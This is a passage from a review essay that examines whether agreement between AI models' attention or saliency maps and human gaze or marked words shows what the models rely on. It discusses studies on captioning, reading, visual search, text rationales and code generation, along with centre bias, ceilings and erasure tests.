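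Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, report a more extreme case. They compared saliency maps from several image classifiers with the gaze of a radiologist reading chest X-rays. One measure was Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 minus the divergence that Jain and Wallace used, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Maps from a classifier called Vision Mamba had the highest similarity, 0.82, but their Pearson correlation with the gaze was −0.01. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate single model, with 64 per cent correct.

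Stefani and colleagues conclude that the model's maps correctly showed where to look but gave no information about how strongly to attend to each place. An explanation less favorable to the model is that any two widely spread maps overlap, whatever they show. In the four-region example, a completely flat map would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.91 to the human map.

### The human ceiling

People look at different places in the same photo, so researchers often report a model's agreement with people as a percentage of the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another. Christian and colleagues correlated each participant's map with every other participant's map of the same photo. The average Spearman correlation was 0.272 when people said what someone in the photo was paying attention to (the social task) and 0.248 when they described the scene. The best of their four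 captioning models correlated with individual people at 0.24 and 0.22 on these tasks. Both figures are 89 per cent of the ceiling, but that percentage is high mainly because the ceiling is low.

A model could score above a ceiling of this kind. If each person's map is a pattern common to everyone plus that person's own random variation, and two people's maps correlate at $r$, then a map of the common pattern alone would correlate with each person's map at $\sqrt{r}$. This correlation is higher because only one of the two maps contains random variation. For the two tasks, the maximum would then be about 0.52 and 0.50, and the best model would reach less than half of it.

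For their other scores, Christian and colleagues used a stricter ceiling, which is how well the averaged map of half the participants predicts the averaged map of the other half. Percentages from studies with different ceilings are therefore not comparable.

### Nearly uniform maps that agree with people

The best model in that study had a map much like the flat one in the example. Christian and colleagues tested two types of decoder, the part that writes the caption. One was an LSTM and the other a transformer, and they paired each with two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. With either encoder, the LSTM decoder came closer to the human ceiling than the transformer decoder did.

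To measure how spread out the maps were, the researchers used normalised entropy over the 196 patches of each image:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention on patch $i$. $H$ is 1 for a uniform map and 0 for attention on a single patch, and $196^H$ gives the number of patches that the attention effectively covers. Human gaze covered about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. The transformer decoders covered between 91 and 148, and the LSTM decoders covered about 195 of the 196.

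An LSTM decoder with weights this even gets almost the same mixture of patches as it would without attention. The small differences between its weights follow people's gaze, but they can hardly show that the model selected the same information as people did. However, the maps average the weights over all the words of a caption, so the weights at a single word may be less even.

Christian and colleagues also scored maps that involve no captioning model. One was a centre map, made by averaging people's fixations on the other 199 photos. Another marked every person in the photo.

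| Map | Social task, % of ceiling | After removing centre bias | Description task, % of ceiling | After removing centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer encoder, LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| Vision transformer encoder, transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Centre map | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
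| Outlines of people | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |

In the description task, the centre map matched human attention better than any of the four trained models did, although it contains no information about the photo. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) gives two main causes of centre bias in people. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and viewers tend to look there first. A model can pick up the photographers' habit from its training photos without any similarity to human vision.

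Comparing a model with a centre map is a version of a more general control called shuffled pairing, in which researchers score the model's map of one photo against people's map of another. Any agreement that remains can't depend on what is in any particular photo.

To remove centre bias from the scores, Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation. It measures how well the model's map $m$ agrees with the human map $h$ beyond what both have in common with the centre map $c$:

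$$r_{mh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mc}\, r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mc}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}$$

The best LSTM model's maps correlated at 0.222 with people's maps from the description task and at 0.55 with the centre map. People's maps correlated at 0.233 with the centre map. With these values, the formula gives about 0.12. Christian and colleagues applied it separately to every participant and photo and got an average of 0.109, about half of the original 0.222. The model's score fell from 89 to 54 percent of the ceiling, and it would have fallen further if they had not recomputed the ceiling in the same way.

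All four models still agreed with people to some extent, so their maps contain information about the particular photo. The LSTM decoders kept their lead in three of four comparisons with the transformer decoder that had the same encoder. In the fourth, the lead shrank from 28 percentage points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

Like centre bias, a tendency to attend to people could produce agreement, whether or not the model had identified what those people were looking at. Every photo in the study contained at least one person, and outlines of people reached 98 per cent of the ceiling in the social task. Removing centre bias hardly changed that score.

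The LSTM decoders beat the matching transformer decoders in all 20 comparisons on five other scores. One of these was the shuffled AUC, which takes its comparison points from places that people fixated in other photos, so a map gains little by concentrating on the centre. Histogram intersection, which penalised the flat map in the invented example, also favoured the LSTM decoders. The transformer decoders' maps were sharper, but evidently often in the wrong places.

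In the other check, Christian and colleagues blurred the models' maps, which raised agreement by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points without changing the order of the four models. Blurring a finished map doesn't change the model that produced it, so gains this large suggest that it is risky to compare maps of different smoothness.

Christian and colleagues point out that flat maps may have an advantage because people have to explore a new photo to find out what is worth describing, while a model takes in all 196 patches at once. A map that covers most of the image scores well on these exploratory fixations. They also note that their LSTM and transformer decoders differed in size and depth, so the type of decoder may not be the only cause of the gap.

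### Choosing a head without inflating the score

An LSTM decoder has one attention map per word, but each transformer decoder in the study had 32 heads, and Molmo had 784, each with its own map. If a researcher tries every head and reports the best, chance alone raises the score. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads whose attention is unrelated to people's, and each measured correlation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best head would still score about 0.065 on average.

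The remedy is to choose the head on some photos and score it on others. Christian and colleagues divided their 200 photos into five groups, chose the best head on four of them and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. Each of the two transformer decoders had the same best head in all five rounds. In this study, choosing and scoring on the same photos would have inflated the correlation by at most 0.003.

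Testing on held-out photos guards against a chance match, but the selected head is still the one whose attention looks most human. The other 31 heads may attend to different parts of the photo and matter more to the caption. Kadir and Sonntag's experiments showed that finding the heads a model needs requires testing their effect on the output.

### Reading times and untrained models

Another control is to score a model before any training. Zou, Zhang and colleagues did this for reading in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (2023). They recorded the eye movements of people who first saw a question, then read a passage and chose one of four answers. They used 800 passages from Chinese high school English exams, and 25 people read each one. The models were BERT and two of its variants, ALBERT and RoBERTa.

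Each model had 144 heads, so every word had 144 attention weights, all taken from the position that produces the model's answer. Zou and colleagues used linear regression to predict each word's total reading time from these weights. They fitted the regression on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The score was the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual total reading time.

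| Source of the prediction | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|
| Older recurrent model with one weight per word | about 0.1 |
| Similarity of each word to the words of the question | about 0.2 |
| Transformers with random, untrained settings | about 0.3 |
| Transformers trained only to predict words | about 0.5 |

The untrained models could not read, yet their attention weights predicted reading time significantly better than chance. Zou and colleagues set the chance level by shuffling the reading times among the words of each passage. This also removes any link between reading time and word length, so a model can beat chance just by giving long words more weight.

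Transformers give more weight to long words because of how they divide up text. They may split "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and Zou and colleagues added up the weights of a word's pieces. Even if every piece got the same weight, a word in two pieces would get twice as much as a word in one. People also look longer at long words, but for other reasons.

Training raised the correlation from about 0.3 to 0.5, but little of that gain can come from learning to answer the questions. The models trained only to predict words answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Further training on the task raised their accuracy to 73 per cent, close to people's 78 per cent. But this further training improved predictions of reading times only for questions about details, not for questions about the passage as a whole.

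Zou and colleagues tested whether the attention weights predicted reading times beyond what other factors explained. They first removed the effects of layout, such as a word's position on the line, and of word length, frequency and predictability. The weights still correlated with the remaining variation in reading times at about 0.3. The researchers then removed the effect of each word's relevance to the question, which they had measured by asking other people to mark the words needed for the answer. The correlation fell to about 0.2, meaning that the weights explained about 4 per cent of the variation that remained.

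That last figure may reflect some deeper similarity between people and models, or just properties of words that the researchers had not measured. The regression also makes the models' attention look more human than it is. It can give a head a negative coefficient, so a head can improve the prediction by attending to words that people pass over quickly. A plain average of the 144 weights from the fully trained models had a correlation of only 0.3.

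The effect of the task is better evidence of a specific match. In the deeper layers of the fully trained models, attention weights were higher for words relevant to the question, which was not true of the models trained only to predict words. People who knew the question in advance also spent longer on relevant words, mainly by rereading them, but relevance did not predict reading times in a separate group who read the passages without a question. Zou and colleagues still caution that human-like attention may not be the only good solution to the task, since different models can solve the same problem with different algorithms.

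### The same photo with a different goal

The strongest evidence that agreement can be specific to a goal comes from keeping the photo fixed and changing the goal. A centre bias or a preference for conspicuous objects would raise agreement under both goals. Zhang's study of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 used this design, with people and models either searching for an object or memorising the scene. If the agreement is specific to the goal, a model's search map should match searchers better than memorisers, and its memory map should match memorisers better than searchers.

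Zhang tested two kinds of map. The first came from places the model named, with up to five points from each of 20 answers. The second came from attention weights inside the model. For searching, these were the weights from the object's name in the prompt to the parts of the image, minus the weights from the rest of the prompt. For memorising, they started from the word "remember". The table gives average Pearson correlations.

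| Map | Object searched for | Search map, searchers | Search map, memorisers | Memory map, memorisers | Memory map, searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named places | Present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, named places | Absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, attention weights | Present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, attention weights | Absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
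| Gemma, named places | Present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, named places | Absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Gemma, attention weights | Present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, attention weights | Absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Agreement was higher under the same goal in all 16 comparisons. Photos without the object are the harder test, because a model can match people only by picking places where the object might be, such as a table for a bottle. Zhang used photos in which the object would have fitted the scene, so people couldn't rule it out at a glance.

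DeepGaze II, a model trained on human fixations, predicts gaze from the image alone, with no information about the viewer's goal. Its correlation with people doing the memory task was 0.46, close to Qwen's 0.48. With people searching for an object that was present, its correlation was only 0.24, compared with 0.73 for Qwen. Agreement in the memory task therefore requires little more than detecting what stands out, while agreement in search depends on the goal.

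Centre bias may also explain part of the difference in the memory task. Memorisers looked closer to the centre than searchers did, and the models had a centre bias only when memorising. A memory map that was weighted towards the centre would therefore fit memorisers better even if it contained nothing specific to the photo. Centre bias can't explain the search results, because the models had none when searching.

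Zhang also subtracted each memory map from the search map of the same photo. This cancels whatever the two maps share and shows which places gained or lost attention when the goal changed. For the places Qwen named, these changes correlated with people's at 0.53 on average when the object was present and 0.31 when it was absent. The correlation was positive in over 99 and 92 per cent of photos, respectively. Comparing each model's changes with people's changes on a different photo would show how much of the correlation comes from a general shift, such as one away from the centre.

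During search, however, the order in which the models listed places matched the order of people's fixations hardly better than a random order did. Any similarity between the models and people here is in which places they select as relevant, not in the order.

A smaller study changes one word in a sentence instead of the goal. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, used 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment in which people listened to a sentence while looking at a scene. One picture shows a boy, a cake and some toys. When people heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before it was mentioned. They did not single out the cake when they heard "the boy will move".

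Shankar and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and estimated how much each object contributed to the fit. In all four, the object that fitted a restrictive verb such as "eat" had a significantly larger advantage over the other objects than it had with a verb such as "move". A map of what stands out in the picture could not produce this effect, because it is the same for both verbs. However, the study compared the models with the general pattern in people's gaze, and it estimated each object's importance, not the models' attention weights.

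### Attention weights and stated guesses

Zhang's two kinds of map support different claims. An attention map comes from numbers the model used while computing its answer. A list of places a model names when asked is itself an answer, and a model could produce a good one from general knowledge about what people look at.

Wang and Vallejo's comparison uses only such guesses, although its title refers to model attention. The researchers prompted the models for 20 to 25 points where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing. They also told the models to prioritise faces, people, vehicles, hazards and text, and to favour the centre slightly if nothing at the edges stood out. They then drew a disk at each point and blurred the result into a map.

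GPT-4o's maps had an average AUC of 0.81, well above the chance level of 0.5, which is the score expected from a map unrelated to where people look. But a map that only marks the centre of each photo would probably score above 0.5 too. The prompt also described some of people's viewing habits, so good scores partly measure how well the models followed instructions. The maps may be useful for predicting gaze, but they don't show which parts of a photo the models would use to judge whether a scene is dangerous.

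Zhang's prompts asked the model where it would look itself, without describing human habits, which makes the answers easier to mistake for a record of its attention. Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Zhang found that when the object was missing, Qwen often concluded that it was absent before listing places where it might have been. Such a list can't be a record of where Qwen looked to reach that conclusion.

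The rows of Zhang's table based on attention weights are therefore the relevant ones for the inference from similar attention. When the object was absent, Qwen's search map correlated at 0.21 with searchers and 0.15 with memorisers, a difference of only 0.06. With named places, the difference was 0.26. Gemma's weights gave a difference of 0.12, but their agreement with people was lower.

Even these differences may partly reflect how Zhang chose the layers. Using 54 photos kept out of the main analysis, Zhang picked the layers whose search maps agreed best with searchers, and chose a separate layer for memory maps. Qwen's search maps came from layers 26 to 44 and its memory maps from layer 24, while Gemma's came from layers 4 to 12 and layer 29, respectively. Using held-out photos prevents a lucky choice of layers from inflating the scores, but the two maps still differ in layer as well as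 in goal. Reading both maps from the same layers would separate the two effects.

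## Studies that measured both agreement with people and importance to the model

If human-like attention shows what a model uses, the attention maps that match people best should also do best in erasure tests. A few studies have measured both agreement with people and performance in erasure tests on the same models, on tasks from judging film reviews to writing code. These studies test the inference more directly than experiments that measure only one of the two, but their results conflict.

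### Reading times, marked words and text models

In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) compared language models with the eye movements of 12 native English speakers. The participants judged the sentiment of 400 sentences from film reviews and searched 407 Wikipedia sentences for a relation between the people or things named. In the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5, attention flow correlated with people's total reading times at about 0.6 on the reviews and 0.4 to 0.6 on Wikipedia. The plain average of the last layer's attention weights hardly correlated with reading times.

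Most of this agreement was not specific to the task. Participants read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences both with the task and without it. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.62 with reading times from the task and at 0.69 with those from ordinary reading. Training BERT on the task left these correlations almost unchanged, at 0.61 and 0.67. Ranking the words by rarity alone gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.58. Readers spend longer on rare words whatever they are reading for, so a model can match them fairly well even if it does the task in an entirely different way.

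To measure importance, Brandl and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on the task more and more of the words in each sentence, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability it gave to the correct answer. They ranked the words by reading times, by attention flow, and by relevance scores from two small networks that they had trained from scratch. They calculated the relevance scores by passing each network's output score back through its layers and dividing it among the words. The table gives their entropy values as the number of words that a ranking effectively covers.

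| Source of the ranking | Agreement with reading times | Words covered, reviews | Words covered, Wikipedia | As a guide to what BERT needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small self-attention network | Low to moderate | 4 | 4 | Among the best two |
| Small convolutional network | Low to moderate | 8 | 8 | Among the best two |
| People's reading times | – | 11 | 10 | Next best on Wikipedia |
| BERT's attention flow | High | 12 | 12 | Behind both small networks |

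The scores that resembled people's reading less were better at finding the words BERT's predictions depended on. Brandl and colleagues connect this with sparsity. A few decisive words, often adjectives in the reviews, quickly move the model towards the right answer, whereas readers' attention and attention flow scores are spread over many words that matter to reading in general.

Sparsity may be only part of the reason, because the small networks had also learned only the task. The test also does not show what the small networks themselves relied on, because another model used their rankings. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with frozen weights has the same limitation.

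The results differ for words that people mark deliberately. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) used three datasets with human rationales. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, whether a passage supports a claim, and which medical occupation a short biography describes. For the pair "Two racers race on motorcycles" and "Two people are racing cars", annotators marked "motorcycles" and "cars" as the reason the sentences contradict each other.

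For each text, Fayyaz and colleagues selected as many words as the annotators had marked. They did this by asking the model to name the words, by taking those with the highest attention weights, and by two gradient methods. Agreement was the F1 score between the two sets of words. They then masked the selected words and counted how often the model changed its answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, in per cent:

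| Words selected by | Agreement, sentence pairs | Answers changed, sentence pairs | Agreement, biographies | Answers changed, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 30.0 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Attention weights | 28.6 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 10.7 |
| Gradient | 44.6 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 15.2 |
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Annotators | – | 51.0 | – | 22.3 |
| Chance | 26.5 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 |

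Masking the words the annotators chose changed more answers than masking the words chosen by any model-based method. The same was true in seven of the nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset, with one tie and one exception (Mistral-7B on the biographies). People who had never seen the models were therefore usually better at finding the decisive words than methods with access to the models' internals. In a task where "motorcycles" and "cars" determine the answer, an accurate model has little other information to use.

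On the sentence pairs and the claims, masking the words chosen by the method that agreed best with people also changed the most answers, in all three models. This was not true of any model on the biographies. Two of the three agreed best with people when asked to name the words, but masking those words changed fewer answers than masking the words chosen by gradients. That dataset has only about 100 texts, so the gap between 18.8 and 16.1 per cent in the table amounts to about three texts. Fayyaz and colleagues also scored agreement on explanations of the correct label but tested importance on explanations of the label the model had predicted, which is a slight mismatch in the design.

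Fine-tuning could also move the two measures in opposite directions. On the biographies, the agreement between Mistral's gradient-based word selection and people's selection rose from 40.8 to 46.9 per cent, while the share of answers that changed when those words were missing fell from 30.3 to 15.9 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional cues and could answer from the remaining words. If so, its explanations became more like people's while it came to depend less on the words that people mark.

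### Photos, saliency maps and human maps

With photos, Shen found a close link between agreement and faithfulness. Shen compared six ways of mapping what Qwen2.5-VL used to answer questions, and scored each against the human maps from Das and colleagues' sharpening task. Shen also ran the deletion test and its reverse, which starts from a blurred photo and restores the patches in order of importance. The last column gives the model's average confidence in its original answer over the first 30 per cent of patches, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the deletion test.

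| Map | Agreement (NSS) | Agreement (Spearman) | Confidence regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen's saliency map | 1.01 | 0.250 | 0.424 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.59 | 0.171 | 0.321 |
| Raw attention | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.020 | 0.251 |
| Attention rollout | −0.08 | −0.010 | 0.133 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.21 | −0.153 | 0.194 |
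| Human maps | – | – | 0.502 |

The six methods rank in nearly the same order by agreement with people as by faithfulness to the model, and the method that agrees most with people is also the most faithful. The rank correlation of NSS is 0.89 with regained confidence and 0.94 with the deletion scores.

One reason may be noise, since a method that produces blotchy maps will match neither people nor the model. Shen blames noise from the early layers for the poor results of gradient-weighted attention over all layers. Cleaning up the maps would then raise both scores, even if the model and people shared only some of their information. So the ranking is better evidence of the quality of the methods than of how human the model is. Shen also mentions earlier researchers who used a different explanation method with the same human maps, got a rank correlation of −0.20, and concluded that such models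 look at quite different regions from people. The models and possibly the photos differed too, but a low score could clearly be due to the method.

Comparing photos instead of methods gives a much weaker link. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, studied two object detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, finding vehicles and people in driving scenes. For each photo, they measured how faithful the detector's saliency map was and how closely it matched the gaze of people searching for vehicles. When they tested faithfulness by restoring parts of the photo, its correlation with human agreement was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. When they deleted parts instead, the correlations were −0.03 and −0.04. Even at 0.18, agreement accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in faithfulness from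 photo to photo, so a map's similarity to human gaze is almost no reason to trust it more than a map of another photo.

Liu and colleagues also treated the human maps as explanations of the models. For the detectors, the human maps were usually more faithful than the saliency maps. The exception was deletion on Faster R-CNN, which they attribute to that model's fragmented maps. For two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, the human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM. People's gaze gave somewhat more faithful maps for these classifiers when they had to explain why the photo showed, say, a lemon than when they only had to name the object.

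They conclude that detectors probably use similar features to people and that classifiers use partly different ones. The claim about classifiers is plausible because a person may recognise a lion at a glance and fixate its eyes, while a classifier can also use the mane, the fur or the grass. When people explain the label, they look at more of the relevant evidence, which would bring their gaze closer to what a classifier uses.

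The conclusion about detectors is less secure because the task largely determines which parts of the image matter. People looking for cars look at cars, and a detector needs the pixels that show a car to find it. Any map that marked the vehicles would probably do well, even a plain outline, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The saliency maps were also a weak comparison. Tuning eight settings of the explanation method to make YOLOv5s's maps more human-like also made them more faithful, but simple smoothing accounted for nearly all of both gains. It raised the correlation with people from 0.36 to 0.67 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081, compared with 0.69 and 0.084 for the full method. In the classifiers, the same kind of tuning raised agreement with people but mostly lowered faithfulness.

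Across these studies, human records were good guides to what mattered to the model when the task left little choice of evidence, as in questions about a photo, searches for vehicles and contradictions between two sentences. They were worse guides when an object had many parts that could identify it. This fits the most basic argument for the inference, that people and models attend to the same place because the answer is there. It gives less support to the idea that agreement reveals a shared way of finding the answer.

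### The four combinations of agreement and importance

Agreement with people and importance to the model occur in all four possible combinations. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan studied a network that clearly needed something people ignore. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. In one training set, each digit had its own colour, so a network could learn the colours instead of the shapes. A network trained on these images was 99.6 per cent accurate when the colours matched the digits, but only 46.1 per cent accurate when the colours were random. Its saliency maps placed the most important pixel in the square in 93.7 per cent of images and on the digit in 4.8 per cent.

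| Match with people | Importance to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gradient-based selection in fine-tuned Mistral on sentence pairs: agreement of 49.7 per cent, and masking changed 50.0 per cent of answers, as many as masking the annotators' words |
| High | Low | Words named by Llama-2 on sentence pairs before fine-tuning: agreement of 45.7 per cent, but masking the entire input changed no answers |
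| Low | High | The coloured square: people would ignore it, but accuracy fell by more than half without its help |
| Low | Low | Attention weights in fine-tuned Llama-3 on sentence pairs: agreement and changed answers both within about two percentage points of chance |

Fayyaz and colleagues found that Llama-2, before fine-tuning, gave almost every pair of sentences the same label. When asked which words mattered for the correct label, it still named many of the words people had marked. A reader would see those words as good reasons for the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on them. After fine-tuning, masking the words it named changed a third of its answers, but its agreement with people was no higher than before.

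People and a model can also use different evidence and both be right, as with Shen's photo of the clay court. Another of Shen's photos shows people in a rowing boat, and the question is whether they are going forward or backward. People attended to the body of the boat, while the model's saliency map highlighted the oars and the splash. The model correctly answered "backward". Both photos would lower the model's agreement score.

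### The best programmer and the least human map

If low agreement were a sign of poor understanding, better models should agree more with people. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on 1,138 short Python programming tasks. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in each task description, on average 7 out of about 30. Six language models wrote code from the same descriptions.

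Kou and colleagues estimated which words mattered to the models in twelve ways. They could use only two of these for GPT-4, because its internals are not public. The first replaces each word in turn with another that fits the context, has the model write the program again, and measures how much the code changes. The second, SHAP, deletes various combinations of words and estimates how much each word contributes on average. Both are forms of erasure, so comparing the words they identify with the programmers' words tests agreement and importance together. The table shows the agreement between the five most important words and the programmers' words, as an F1 score in per cent.

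| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Agreement, words replaced | Agreement, words deleted (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7 | 47.1 | 30.0 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2 | 44.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6 | 45.2 | 30.3 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6 | 46.9 | 30.2 |

GPT-4 solved almost three times as many tasks as the next model, but by the first measure its important words matched the programmers' words far less often than any other model's did. CodeParrot failed nearly every task but agreed with people as well as any model did. The highest agreement in the study, 60.8 per cent over the top ten words, came from the attention weights in CodeParrot's last layer.

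Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a way of reasoning unlike a programmer's. The SHAP results don't support this, since GPT-4 scores marginally highest and the six models barely differ. SHAP may be too noisy to separate them, because the researchers used only 50 altered versions for descriptions of about 30 words. But the replacement method may also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. A capable model can often work out what a description means despite one wrong word, so it writes the same program and the word appears unimportant. The method also counts any change in the code as a sign that the word matters, even if only the style changes and the program is equally correct.

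The models these researchers tested are now old, and the result doesn't establish a trend in which stronger models agree less with people. It does show that measuring agreement can't replace testing whether a model can do the task. Bang and colleagues found the same with 195 image classifiers, where some accurate classifiers agreed little with people and some that agreed well were inaccurate. Agreement also didn't predict how well a classifier adapted to a new set of images after seeing one example of each category.

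### Whether to judge explanations by human agreement

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* makes the fullest case against choosing explanation methods by their agreement with people. It compares an explanation method to a telescope, which astronomers want to show what is in the sky, not what they expected to see. If a heatmap of a brain scan misses the tumour, the model may have ignored the tumour, or the method may have misrepresented the model's reasoning. An agreement score does not distinguish between the two. A researcher who chooses the method with the highest agreement leaves the model unchanged and may discard the one method that exposed its mistake.

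The work also argues more formally that neither agreement nor faithfulness can serve as a measure of the other. Agreement depends on the explanation and on what people marked, while faithfulness depends on the explanation and on the model, so the two scores are independent once the explanation is fixed.

That inference is too strong. Two examiners' marks may be independent given the essay, but good essays will still tend to get high marks from both. In the same way, agreement and faithfulness can rise together across many explanations, as they did across Shen's six methods. We have to measure them to find out whether they do, and the low correlations that Liu and colleagues found from photo to photo are better evidence against the criterion than the diagram is.

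The practical objection is that an explanation can look right when the model's answer is wrong, which may lead people to accept that answer. In an earlier experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours from 25 scans with the help of a model's opinion and a heatmap. They rated how well each heatmap fitted their own judgement from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.5 when a surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it did not. Convincing heatmaps may have led surgeons to agree with the model, but surgeons who had already reached the same diagnosis would probably also find the heatmap more convincing.

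The same work reports that, among 16 explanation methods, those with higher average agreement with people produced more misleading explanations, meaning human-like maps for wrong predictions. This follows almost automatically, because if a method makes maps look more human in general and the model's errors stay the same, more of those errors will come with human-like maps. The finding is still a useful warning against choosing a method because its maps look human.

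A simple formula shows what is lost when explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers. Suppose people accept a model's answer with probability $p$, whether or not it is correct, and otherwise rely on their own independent judgement. The accuracy of the two together is

$$a_{\text{team}} = p\,a_{\text{model}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{person}}$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the team can never be more accurate than its better member. If the model's accuracy is 0.9, the person's is 0.8, and the person accepts 70 per cent of the model's answers, the team's accuracy is 0.87. If the explanations instead look convincing mainly when the model is right, so that the person accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to about 0.94. To decide whether to trust an answer, people need explanations that are more plausible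 for right answers than for wrong ones, and a high average plausibility doesn't provide that.

Bang and colleagues instead defend using agreement to compare models. They average the agreement over a whole dataset. They also use the same explanation method for every model, so a difference in the scores is more likely to come from the models. This use is partly compatible with the critique of plausibility, according to which training a model for higher agreement under a fixed method can lead it to learn features more like those people use.

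In one test, they trained two networks to recognise smiles. Most of the smiling people in the first network's training photos had black hair, compared with half in the second's. On test photos with the same imbalance as the first set, the first network was slightly more accurate, at 93.6 against 91.8 per cent. But its most important pixel never fell on the mouth, whereas the second network's did in 26.3 per cent of photos. On balanced photos, the first network's accuracy fell to 66.2 per cent. They could identify the faulty network from the agreement score without first suspecting hair colour.

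The comparison works only between similar models. With plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because their gradient maps come out as rectangular patches. The range of scores also depends on the explanation method. The overlap between the saliency maps and the boxes people drew around objects ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM.

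### Whether a mismatch says more than a match

Many researchers who doubt that a match proves anything still treat a mismatch as a warning. The experiment with coloured squares allows a rough check, because it includes a network known to rely on the shapes of the digits and one known to rely on the colours. The most important pixel fell on the digit in 69.9 per cent of images for the first network and 4.8 per cent for the second. Suppose a researcher has one of the two networks, doesn't know which, and looks at a single image:

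$$P(\text{shape} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.699}{0.699 + 0.048} \approx 0.94, \qquad P(\text{shape} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.301}{0.301 + 0.952} \approx 0.24$$

The probability that the network uses the shapes rises from 50 to 94 per cent after a match and falls to 24 per cent after a mismatch, so a match is more informative. The difference is even larger for the smile networks, where a match with the mouth makes it almost certain that the network is the one trained on balanced photos, while a mismatch only lowers that probability to 42 per cent. A sound network's map often misses the expected region, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that a network is unsound.

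These figures depend on where the shortcut is. The coloured square and the hair lie outside the regions that people would mark, so a network that relies on them rarely matches people by accident. If the shortcut lay inside the region, both kinds of network would match people, and a match would not help tell them apart. Bang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises apples only by their colour because every apple in its training photos was red. Its map would highlight the apple, as a person's would.

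Whether a model appears to differ from people also depends on what researchers accept as the human answer. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced photos of faces, and all three reached an accuracy of 92 or 93 per cent. The most important pixel fell on the mouth in 84 per cent of photos for one network, 39 per cent for another and 0.2 per cent for the last, which mostly used the nose. If researchers accepted only the mouth, the last network would look as suspect as the one that had learned hair colour. But it could not have learned that shortcut from its training photos, and people can also recognise a smile from other parts of the face.

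Another weakness of searching for mismatches after an error is that the mismatch may not have caused the error. Kou and colleagues examined 211 faulty programs and judged that the model's attention could explain 57 of the errors. In 32 of these, the model had given little weight to an important word or phrase, such as the condition that a letter may occur "zero or more" times. But GPT-4 and CodeGen also missed many of the words programmers selected overall, and presumably still wrote some correct programs. To show that the omissions cause errors, researchers would have to count them in correct programs too, or make the missed words more prominent and see whether the code improves.

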